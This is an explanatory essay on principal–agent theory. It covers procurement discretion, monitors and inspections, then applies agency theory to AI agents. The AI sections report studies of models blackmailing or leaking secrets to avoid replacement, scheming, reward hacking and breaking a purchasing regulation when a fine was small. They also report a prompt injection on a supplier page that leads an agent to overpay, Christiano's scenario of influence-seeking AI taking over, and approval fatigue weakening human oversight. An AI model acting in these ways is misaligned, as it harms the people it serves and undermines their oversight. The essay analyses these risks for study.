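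Being able to pay suppliers at once is unlikely to explain all of the reduction in the prices officers got. Even if cash had avoided a six-month delay on every purchase, suppliers would have had to charge interest of 242 per cent a year to account for the whole saving. Officers with more autonomy spent 16 per cent more time on purchasing. They spent less time negotiating with the Accountant General's staff, and cared less about finding suppliers who could help them get approvals.

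Bandiera and colleagues found that when officers had more freedom, the highest prices they paid fell too. They checked this because officers might have paid less for most things while making a few very corrupt purchases.

The experiment's main limitation is that it covered only simple goods and officers who already had their jobs. An officer buying medical scanners has more room to choose something unsuitable, and a job with less supervision may eventually attract people who want to steal.

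### Competing bandits

Bandiera and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the officer and the monitor may each be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt, or may be so slow that suppliers charge more. Suppose a box of paper costs 100 rupees when both do their jobs well. The table gives illustrative prices for each combination.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
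| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 118 |
| Bad officer | 120 | 108 | 122 |
| Average, if half of officers are bad | 110 | 104 | 120 |

A good monitor restrains a bad officer, which lowers the price from 120 to 108. A bad monitor makes a good officer pay 118 instead of 100, perhaps by demanding a bribe to approve the purchase. When both are bad, the price is 122, higher than the 120 a bad officer pays when left alone. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described this effect in 1993, and economists call it *competing bandits*. Two officials who can each block a purchase will each demand a share, and neither cares that his demand makes the purchase more expensive for the other.

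If half of the monitors are bad as well, the average price with a monitor is 112, more than the 110 the government would pay without one. A monitor reduces the average price only if fewer than three in eight monitors are bad, so monitors have to be clearly better than the people they monitor.

The model also explains why performance pay may disappoint. Suppose the bonus is large enough to make every officer behave well. Under a good monitor the average price falls by 4 rupees, from 104 to 100. Under a bad monitor it falls by only 2, from 120 to 118, because the monitor keeps the price high whatever the officer does.

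To see whether this happened in Punjab, Bandiera and colleagues used the share of each monitor's approvals made in June to identify bad monitors. Government offices lose any money they have not spent by the end of June, so a monitor who holds up payments will approve an unusually large number of them that month.

Autonomy had no effect on prices where the monitor approved less than about 22 per cent of purchases in June, and reduced them by about 15 per cent where the share was higher. By contrast, performance bonuses reduced prices by about 6 per cent under the quicker monitors and had no effect where the June share was above 48 per cent.

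These results fit the model well, but they are less certain than the average effect of autonomy. Bandiera and colleagues thought of this comparison only after registering the experiment and talking to the officers, and patterns found after the fact are more likely to be due to chance. They also could not assign monitors at random, since each district has its own. Districts with slow monitors may therefore differ from the rest in some other way, although they had similar populations, poverty rates and levels of health and education.

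The June share also cannot distinguish a slow monitor who is corrupt from one who is merely inefficient, though the effect on an officer trying to buy paper may be much the same.

### Letting inspectors choose where to go

Discretion can also be useful to the monitor. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate for a random group of factories. They assigned the extra inspections at random, so inspectors could not choose which of these factories to visit. The factories complied with pollution standards only slightly more often.

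When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it focused on those it expected to pollute most. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Targeting also explains why the legislative committee that followed up complaints did better than one that investigated at random.

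The threefold difference comes from simulations of a model the researchers fitted to the experiment, so the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for the small effect of the extra inspections. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, so it could gain from better measurement as well as from keeping its discretion.

An inspector who can choose which factories to visit can also skip some in return for a favour, and this result does not measure that disadvantage of targeting. In Gujarat, the benefit of the inspectors' knowledge seems to have outweighed the risk.

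### When discretion helps friends

Ferenc Szucs found much less favourable results in Hungary. A reform there let public bodies award contracts below a certain expected value without an open auction. The bodies set the expected value themselves, and many set it just under the limit. Szucs found that the extra discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors, as one would expect if officials favoured particular firms.

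Hungarian officials chose to place some contracts just under the limit, which partly explains why these differ from contracts just over it. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore be misleading. Szucs used the timing of the reform to separate the effect of discretion from the effect of this manipulation, which requires more assumptions than an experiment that assigns discretion at random.

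Hungary and Punjab also removed different safeguards. The Hungarian reform let officials avoid competition between suppliers. The Punjab reform removed only a gatekeeper who could delay payment, and officers still had to follow the usual purchasing rules, including the rule about quotations. An official who wants to help a friend's firm benefits much more from the Hungarian change.

### Why the results differ

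The monitors in these studies had very different powers. The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil examined spending and reported on it publicly, but they could not hold up a payment to get a bribe, as the Accountant General's staff in Punjab could. Bandiera and colleagues therefore recommend checking purchases afterwards, because an officer has less reason to bribe someone who cannot block the purchase. Their experiment is evidence against requiring prior approval from a bad monitor, but it provides little evidence against audits like Olken's.

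Who pays the monitor also matters. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to report on their pollution, which gave the auditors a reason to please the factories. In an earlier experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standards, and the factories polluted less.

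Researchers may get better results than a government would, because they replace some of the agents who normally run the system. Bandiera and colleagues cite an attendance scheme that used cameras. It worked when researchers ran it, but a government version failed because staff did not impose the penalties they were supposed to.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In a 2014 version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that factories in Gujarat assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards. By those measures the program looked successful, and only measuring pollution showed how little had changed. Similarly, an auditor in Punjab could have found every receipt in order for a pen bought at four times its worth. Comparing prices would expose that waste, but not whether the office needed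 the pen. Neither price comparisons nor Olken's core samples would detect a job given to the project head's nephew.

The third difference is whether courts or voters act on what an audit reveals about an official. Brazilian audits led to more prosecutions mainly where there was a court nearby, and Indonesian audits worked best on village heads who would soon face voters. In Puerto Rico, according to research that Avis and colleagues cite, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but only for a short time.

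Strong institutions may also reduce the need for strict rules. Bandiera and colleagues cite a cross-country comparison by Bosio, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, which found that laws restricting how officials make purchases help in most low-income countries and do harm in richer ones. But a country's income is a poor guide to individual cases. It would suggest tighter rules for Pakistan and looser ones for Hungary, while the studies of those two countries suggest the opposite. A government deciding whether to add a monitor would learn more by comparing the monitor's incentives with those of the official being checked.

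## How far does the theory carry over to AI systems?

Suppose the town council replaces its purchasing officer with an AI agent, a program that can search suppliers' websites, compare prices and place orders by itself. Most such agents run on a *language model*, a system that its developer trains on huge amounts of text and then trains to follow instructions. The council still saves time and gives up some control. But several of agency theory's assumptions about the officer may not hold for the AI agent.

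### Interests of its own

The officer may overpay for paper because she wants to help her brother or go home early. A program has neither of these motives, but it could still have something like interests if training had left it with stable preferences that affected its work.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such preferences in seven language models by asking each to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as two policies, or saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on some of a model's answers correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the others.

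The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. A panel of other language models judged the texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised. When the judges compared a text written for an outcome the model ranked highly with one written for an outcome it ranked low, they preferred the first 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. A model can therefore have consistent preferences that make no difference to how well it works.

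Some evidence, however, suggests that an AI agent can act as if it had interests in some situations. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. This behavior is much less predictable than an official's preference for an easy life.

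### Refusing the job

The shopkeeper had to pay her manager $40,000 because he could earn that much elsewhere. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) represents the agent's freedom to turn down a contract by giving him one action that costs him nothing, so no contract can leave him worse off than refusing it.

An AI agent has no other job it could take, and the council pays the companies that supply the agent rather than the agent itself. Language models do refuse some requests, but usually because their developers trained them to, so a higher fee is unlikely to lead them to accept.

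Some of Zhou and Ackerman's models refused to write for a sponsor with a harmful cause. When the models did write for such a sponsor, the judges preferred the result to work written without a sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. Poor work should worry a principal more than refusals, because it is harder to notice.

### Pay and punishment

When Zhou and Ackerman's prompts to language models included a plea to do well because the competition was important, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but rewards that matched their stated preferences did not improve it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) goes too far when it argues that a language model has no effort to hold back because each request sets off a fixed computation, whether or not the request mentions money.

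In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models and also found that wording about incentives had no detectable effect. Giving the agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats these resources as the machine equivalent of pay, but in this experiment they look more like a faster computer for a clerk, which improves her work whether or not she values it.

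*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model except Llama 3 put in more effort and performed better when threatened with losing money than when promised a gain. The models had no money to lose, so this may be another effect of wording, like the plea to do well.

The threat of an audit also affects models unevenly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers told AI agents that a human auditor would review every change they made to a set of files. Cheating fell overall, but the effect missed the preregistered threshold and came mainly from one model, GPT-5.6. DeepSeek and Qwen did not change their behavior, although they had cited deterrence most often when refusing to cheat in an earlier part of the study.

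A principal can still impose sanctions of a kind. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists lower scores during training, tighter restrictions on what an agent may do, and exclusion from future work. These can change the agent or limit the damage it does, even if it doesn't fear them. The council therefore doesn't need job rents or bonds, but it still needs audits. Audits may not deter an AI agent as they deterred Indonesian village officials, but they can find mistakes in time to correct them.

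### Aims that someone designed

In the drinking-water example, the legislature had to take the agency's bias as given, whereas the developer of an AI agent can try to change the agent's aims.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. All of them avoided risk, some more strongly than others depending on which company made them. They then trained one openly available model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. A legislature that could train its agency's preferences in this way would set the agency's bias to zero and would not need a cap.

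In this experiment, though, the attitude to risk was a single number, and few principals can express what they want that way. The models' choices also changed with irrelevant details, such as an option's position in the list. A developer who can give a system any aim may also give it the wrong one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term *reward misspecification* for giving a system an imperfect or incomplete objective, and *reward hacking* for a system's use of loopholes in that objective to score well.

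### Knowing what to ask for

Agency theory also assumes that the principal understands the task at least roughly. The shopkeeper knows she wants profit, even though she does not know which product line is best.

Ellis and Huang (2026) argue in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that an AI agent can fail its principal simply because she cannot put what she wants into words. For example, a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long stopover.

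In one experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the instructions correctly predicted 71 per cent of a person's later choices. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74 per cent, and two of those choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. The difference is small, but people were no better than chance at picking which agent would represent them better.

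A principal also has to know what the agent might do. The shopkeeper can protect herself from theft because she knows that managers sometimes steal. A central question in the dispute over how badly delegation to AI systems could go wrong is whether people will know what those systems might do.

### Could ordinary agency problems end in catastrophe?

The dispute began when the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes how people might gradually lose control to automated systems.

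Part of Christiano's argument is that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. People would correct such measures for a while, until the systems became too complex for them to understand.

The other part concerns training, which searches through a vast number of possible programs and keeps those that perform well. A program that sought influence would also perform well, since good performance is how it would gain influence. Such programs might be useful and well behaved for years, then stop cooperating once people could no longer recover, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.

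The argument about measurement fits Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, but their remedy of weaker bonuses works only if someone notices which tasks the agent is neglecting. The argument about influence is more speculative. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking programs. He saw some reason for hope because training changes programs gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

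In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that this did not fit what economists know about agents. He argued that losses from delegation probably grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose agents produce $100 of value and the principal loses $20 of it. If better agents produce $200, she loses about $40 and keeps $160 instead of $80. She would be worse off only if she lost more than 60 per cent of the larger amount, and Hanson knew of no research suggesting losses that large.

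He added that most economic models already assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents earn only modest rents. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse with cleverer advisers. On this view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

The models are less reassuring about capable agents than Hanson suggests. A model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents become smarter. Some models do vary how much the agent knows, and in these, more knowledge can hurt the principal. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, for example, the legislature did better with an amateur agency than with an expert one. But its loss from deciding alone would have been more than three times its loss with either agency, which supports Hanson.

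Research on AI is also mixed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that more capable AI agents often scored higher on a flawed measure while doing worse at what their designers wanted. A more capable agent can therefore serve the principal worse if the principal never corrects the measure. However, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a capable agent with imperfect aims can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but much less capable one.

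Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, took up the example of the child ruler in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He pointed out that Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his own protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, ruled for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions punish serious abuse. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds for AI only if institutions or rivals can detect and punish abuse by powerful AI systems.

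The examples of deposed child rulers show only that an agent can ruin a principal completely. They cannot show that clever advisers are dangerous, because they leave out the children whose advisers served them well. One reader suggested comparing how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones, since a larger gap in ability between ruler and adviser should make children lose theirs more often.

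Armstrong's point about punishment is stronger, and it fits the honesty condition, because the less likely a principal is to catch her agent stealing, the more she has to pay to keep him honest. Yet the Indian textile owners avoided ruin despite weak courts, because they knew the risk and did not hire outside managers. People might likewise stop using AI agents they could not control, if they found out in time. In Christiano's scenario they might not find out in time, because the systems behave well until it is too late.

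Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and consulted several economists. They concluded that existing models neither support nor refute Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence and do the damage later. Agency models do not cover what an agent does with its earnings.

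Small rents could add up. Suppose AI systems kept 2 per cent of a country's income and saved all of it, while people saved a tenth of the rest. The systems would then control about 17 per cent of each year's new savings. But this assumes that they can keep what they gain. A program that someone switches off after each task has no obvious way to save, and the owner of an AI system would normally collect its earnings.

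Carlier and Davidson also considered sudden accidents, in which an AI agent does something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so in these models she would never hire one who was likely to ruin her. This assumption partly explains the modest losses that reassured Hanson. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

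Hanson answered that real principals overlook things all the time, so economists would have good reason to build better models if the ones that ignore this missed many real problems. Carlier and Davidson doubted that models with unaware principals would teach anyone much. If a model assumes that the agent has a disastrous option the principal doesn't know about, the disaster follows almost automatically.

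Their conclusion seems right about catastrophe. Agency theory can help estimate how many resources AI systems might divert in ordinary use, but it cannot show whether they will seek influence or whether people will notice. Hanson's argument still matters because it shows that a catastrophe would take more than larger versions of the failures economists already study.

### A reward is an incomplete contract

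Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use a different part of economics, the theory of incomplete contracts, to explain why an AI system may do the wrong thing. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every situation. No one can write such a contract, and they argue that designers of AI systems have the same difficulty writing a *reward function*, the rule that scores a system's actions during training.

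| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| No one can think of every situation | The designer overlooks harmful side effects |
| Drafting takes time and money | Design and engineering take time and money |
| A court could not verify some terms | No known method can teach the system some aims |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward later |

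Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it carries across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, and when someone later puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over. A worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, even if her contract does not mention it. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, because she knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would be ashamed of breaking the vase.

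A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem, because the worker should ignore the vase if the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation and count the expected condemnation against those actions.

Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about what people approve of, so they are much less likely than the robot to miss something as obvious as a vase. Local knowledge is harder to supply. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), human programmers interpret incomplete instructions using what they know about their organisation and its customers, while AI agents search systematically and exploit what the instructions leave out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an AI agent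 does not know an organisation's standards unless someone provides them, and faces no real consequences for breaking them. If the council told an agent to get the lowest price per sheet, it might order ten years' supply of paper without knowing, as the old officer would have, that the schools had nowhere to put it.

### When AI agents work for each other

In some systems, one AI agent divides a job among several others and combines their answers. Rauba and colleagues argue that such a system has a principal–agent problem if the agents know things their supervisor does not and have conflicting goals.

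The supervisor could lack information for several reasons. Each agent reads different documents, no one can fully interpret an agent's internal calculations, and a supervisor that is a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A human supervisor could read more of the record, but this might take longer than doing the job themselves.

On conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues cite evidence of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its principal does not share. They call it moral hazard when the system misbehaves in secret while doing the job, and adverse selection when it appears trustworthy until people give it more freedom. Economists already have remedies for both, including audits, screening and reputation systems.

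Some of these remedies assume that the agent will respond to incentives. Rauba and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that language models fit economic models better than people do, because developers train them to maximise an objective. But a language model that scored well in training may not pursue the reward its next principal offers, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that it often does not. Audits and limits on what the agent can do are therefore safer than bonuses.

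Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that a principal can lose just as much when the agent has no interests of its own. They imagine a factory whose AI agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's prices as unavailable. The agent follows it and overpays by 20 per cent forty times before the monthly review.

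The agent gained nothing from this. It acted on information that the factory would have rejected, and the factory could not see its reasoning. Incomplete instructions can cause similar losses. For example, an agent that is supposed to resolve customers' complaints quickly might close them without resolving them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds out-of-date memory and conflicting policies to these causes.

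Such losses can accumulate as agents pass work along a chain. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3 per cent of what the principal intended, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about 26 per cent. This is the same control loss that Williamson described, and the calculation has the same weakness as his, because the 3 per cent is only an assumption.

Both accounts can be true of different failures, but they call for different checks. Surprise inspections help against an agent that behaves well only when it detects a check. If the agent has misread a web page, surprise inspections are no better than announced ones, and comparing its work with an independent source is more useful. A principal who does not know which problem she has should start with controls that work against both, such as spending limits and orders she can cancel.

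### Whose agent is it?

The council's AI agent may have several principals. One company developed the language model, a second built it into a purchasing service, and a school secretary types in the requests. Suppose the second company tells the agent to favour suppliers that pay a commission, and the secretary asks for the cheapest paper. If the agent chooses a supplier that pays commission, the secretary will see this as diversion, but the second company will think the agent did its job.

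*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal that the law identify the principal by who is involved in the task, who supervises the agent and who can directly control it. In this example, those could be three different parties.

The developer's influence lasts after the sale. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which language models acted as shopping assistants, and their earlier training could override what the customer wanted. A firm that deploys a model may have the same problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that standard theories of delegation assume an organisation can set and revise the limits on its own decisions. A firm that rents a language model usually cannot remove the limits its developer trained into it.

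*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how language models deal with conflicting demands. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A state regulation required the company to use environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

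When the assistant's instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100 per cent in the other five. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Complied with the rule alone | Complied when told of a small fine |
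|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

The company, not the models, would have paid the fine. The models seem to have treated the rule as one more cost to their employer, and an unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less on average than definitely paying $2,400 more for toner. They served the company's interests at the expense of the state. Pressure from managers and employees also led to many violations.

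The models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, so ignorance of it does not explain these results. This supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that a machine has to give weight to a community's rules as well as know them. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the experiment covered one kind of simulated purchase and most of the models were openly available rather than the most capable on the market.

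Developers try to settle such conflicts by training models to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI says it trained GPT-OSS-120B this way, and the model obeyed the rule in both versions. But Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply, so a firm has to test a model before relying on it.

A ranking also does not align the parties' interests. Even if the AI agent wants nothing for itself, the company that provides the purchasing service wants its commission. Ordinary agency theory applies to that company, even where it fits the software badly, because the company can turn down the council's business, responds to payment and has reason to fear a lawsuit.

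## Does delegating to AI still save effort once checking is counted?

A town council can hire an AI agent for very little money, but someone still has to check its work. Suppose the council's accountant needs 4 hours to work out the schools' budgets for a term. She can brief an AI agent in 15 minutes and check its work thoroughly in another 2 hours. If she misses an error, the schools order the wrong supplies, which takes 60 hours to fix.

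The table assumes that she makes no errors herself and that a full check finds all of the agent's.

| | Hours she spends | Average hours lost to errors | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work herself | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegates and checks | 2.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Delegates without checking, 5% error rate | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Delegates without checking, 2% error rate | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.55 |

A full check takes 2 hours and prevents an average loss of 60*p* hours, where *p* is the agent's error rate, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent. If the agent's error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, she should therefore stop checking in full. Errors will then reach the schools in one term out of 50, whereas full checking caught them all, even though the agent has improved.

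A quick check may be better than either. If half an hour is enough to find 80 per cent of the errors, she saves 2.65 hours at the higher error rate and 3.01 hours at the lower one. As with the purchasing officer's audits, the first part of the checking achieves the most.

The accountant also has less reason to check if other people suffer from her mistakes. Suppose half of the 60 hours falls on school staff. At a 5 per cent error rate, skipping the full check now saves her 2.25 hours, compared with 1.75 if she checks. But the school staff lose an average of 1.5 hours when she skips it, so together they save only 0.75 hours.

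### When agents' work outgrows the checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = *wt*/*S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time it takes for a mistake to show up and *S* is the checker's experience. A mistake in a program may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. The delay counts as a cost because the checker remains responsible until the result is known.

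A firm automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker, and it checks the result if checking costs less than it is willing to spend. More computing power makes agents cheaper but doesn't change the cost of checking their work. Firms therefore automate more and more tasks that are too expensive for them to check.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting loss a leak:

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

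*L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people verify, and *τ* is alignment, which measures how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 600 of them, and *τ* is 0.9. The leak is (1 − 0.9) × 400 = 40 units. If the agents' work doubles and people still verify 600 units, the leak rises to 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 units. To keep it at 40, people would have to verify 1,600 units, or developers would have to raise *τ* to about 0.97.

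The formula treats all unchecked work as equally risky. If the 1,000 units include 100 bad ones, checking 600 at random finds 60. A checker who can tell which work is most likely to be wrong might find 90, reducing the leak to 10. This is why the pollution inspectors in Gujarat did much better than random checks. The formula also assumes that all verified work is good, which is too optimistic if people approve work without reading it closely. Measuring *τ* is also hard, because it matters most for the work that nobody checks.

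Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become harder as experience becomes scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over. When experts correct an agent, their corrections also help developers train its replacement. Practice in realistic simulations could make up for some of the lost experience.

In the model, the effect of experience on the cost of checking depends on wages. If wages stay fixed, more experienced people can check work more cheaply. If wages rise faster than experience, the most experienced people become the most expensive checkers, because their higher pay outweighs the savings from their faster work. A shortage of experts would probably make checking more expensive either way, but the model does not establish by how much.

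The argument about who bears the damage is stronger. A firm that bears only half the harm its agents cause will stop checking once another dollar of checking prevents less than two dollars of harm. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the damage. In the accountant's case, making her responsible for all 60 hours would make the full check worthwhile again at a 5 per cent error rate.

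### Using AI to check AI

The gap between work and checking would be much smaller if AI systems could do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that this would be cheap, but warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. If both learned from similar data, the checker may accept the agent's mistakes as correct.

Suppose using an AI checker takes three minutes of the accountant's time. In tests it finds 90 per cent of errors, so at a 5 per cent error rate she expects to save 3.4 hours. But because the checker is so similar to her own agent, it finds only 40 per cent of that agent's errors, and she saves 1.9 hours.

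This is still slightly more than she would save by checking everything herself. In this example, the AI checker is the better choice if it finds more than 35 per cent of the errors. Shared blind spots therefore don't justify avoiding AI checkers altogether, but they may lead the accountant to trust her agent with work where a mistake would lose her far more than 60 hours.

Catalini and colleagues go further and assume that relying on AI checkers greatly speeds up the agents' drift away from what people want. This assumption is the weakest part of their argument, because even an imperfect check normally catches something. Relying on AI checkers could still make matters worse if firms responded by deploying many more agents or dismissing their human checkers.

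People may also be poor checkers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers each worked on a programming task. Partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests.

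The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Given the same commands, an automated check that uses an AI system to block risky ones stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check caught, but only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. The testers and the automated check therefore seem to have shared some blind spots. Using both instead of the automated check alone would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

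The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. They were also approving single commands in the middle of other work, which is very different from spending two hours checking a finished budget. The experiment is good evidence against relying on frequent requests for permission, but it does not show that careful human review is useless. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that the automated check let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

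### Why people stop paying attention

People may stop checking an agent's work if the agent is usually right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studied this problem before today's AI agents existed. It takes Aghion and Tirole's model of authority and replaces the principal's own search with an AI system, which finds her favourite project with some probability and without effort. The agent in the model is still a human worker.

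As in the original model, the worker tries less hard when he doesn't have the final say. He also tries less hard as the AI improves, even when he has the final say, because he can fall back on the AI.

In the table's example, the principal values her favourite project at 1 and the worker's favourite at 0.8. The worker values his own favourite at 1 and hers at 0.5, and his cost of effort is half the square of his chance of success.

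| Chance that the AI succeeds | Worker's chance of success if the AI decides | Principal's payoff if the AI decides | Principal's payoff if the worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.712 | **0.740** |
| 50% | 50% | 0.700 | **0.725** |
| 75% | 25% | **0.800** | 0.781 |
| 90% | 10% | **0.908** | 0.845 |

An AI that succeeds half of the time leaves the principal worse off than having no AI, whoever makes the decision. If the AI decides, she gains only when it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps the worker alert. She may also choose one that recommends projects the worker dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid following it.

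These results hold only if the worker's effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI. If his effort barely responds, or if his aims are very different from the principal's, a better AI always helps her. The model also assumes that the AI either finds the right answer or reports nothing. A language model can give a wrong answer that sounds very confident, so a worker's inattention may do more harm than these results imply.

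In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that attention fades, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue".

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

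The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Plans appear less often than requests to run a command, and they are easier to compare with what the user wanted. A principal with limited attention may therefore do best to focus on the plan and leave most individual steps to automated checks.

People already seem to divide decisions this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

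Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

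They have therefore moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. This saves time, but it works only if they notice a problem before the agent does something they cannot undo. The figures do not show how many problems they miss.

Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing how to program. In the 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert in the task led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic could verify success in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge, compared with 15 per cent for novices. This supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that experience makes agents easier to supervise. However, an AI system rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by looking at what the user asked the agent to verify, so users whose sessions went well may have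 looked more expert.

### What happened when programmers delegated more

Programming provides the best evidence so far on whether checking uses up the time AI agents save. Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the program.

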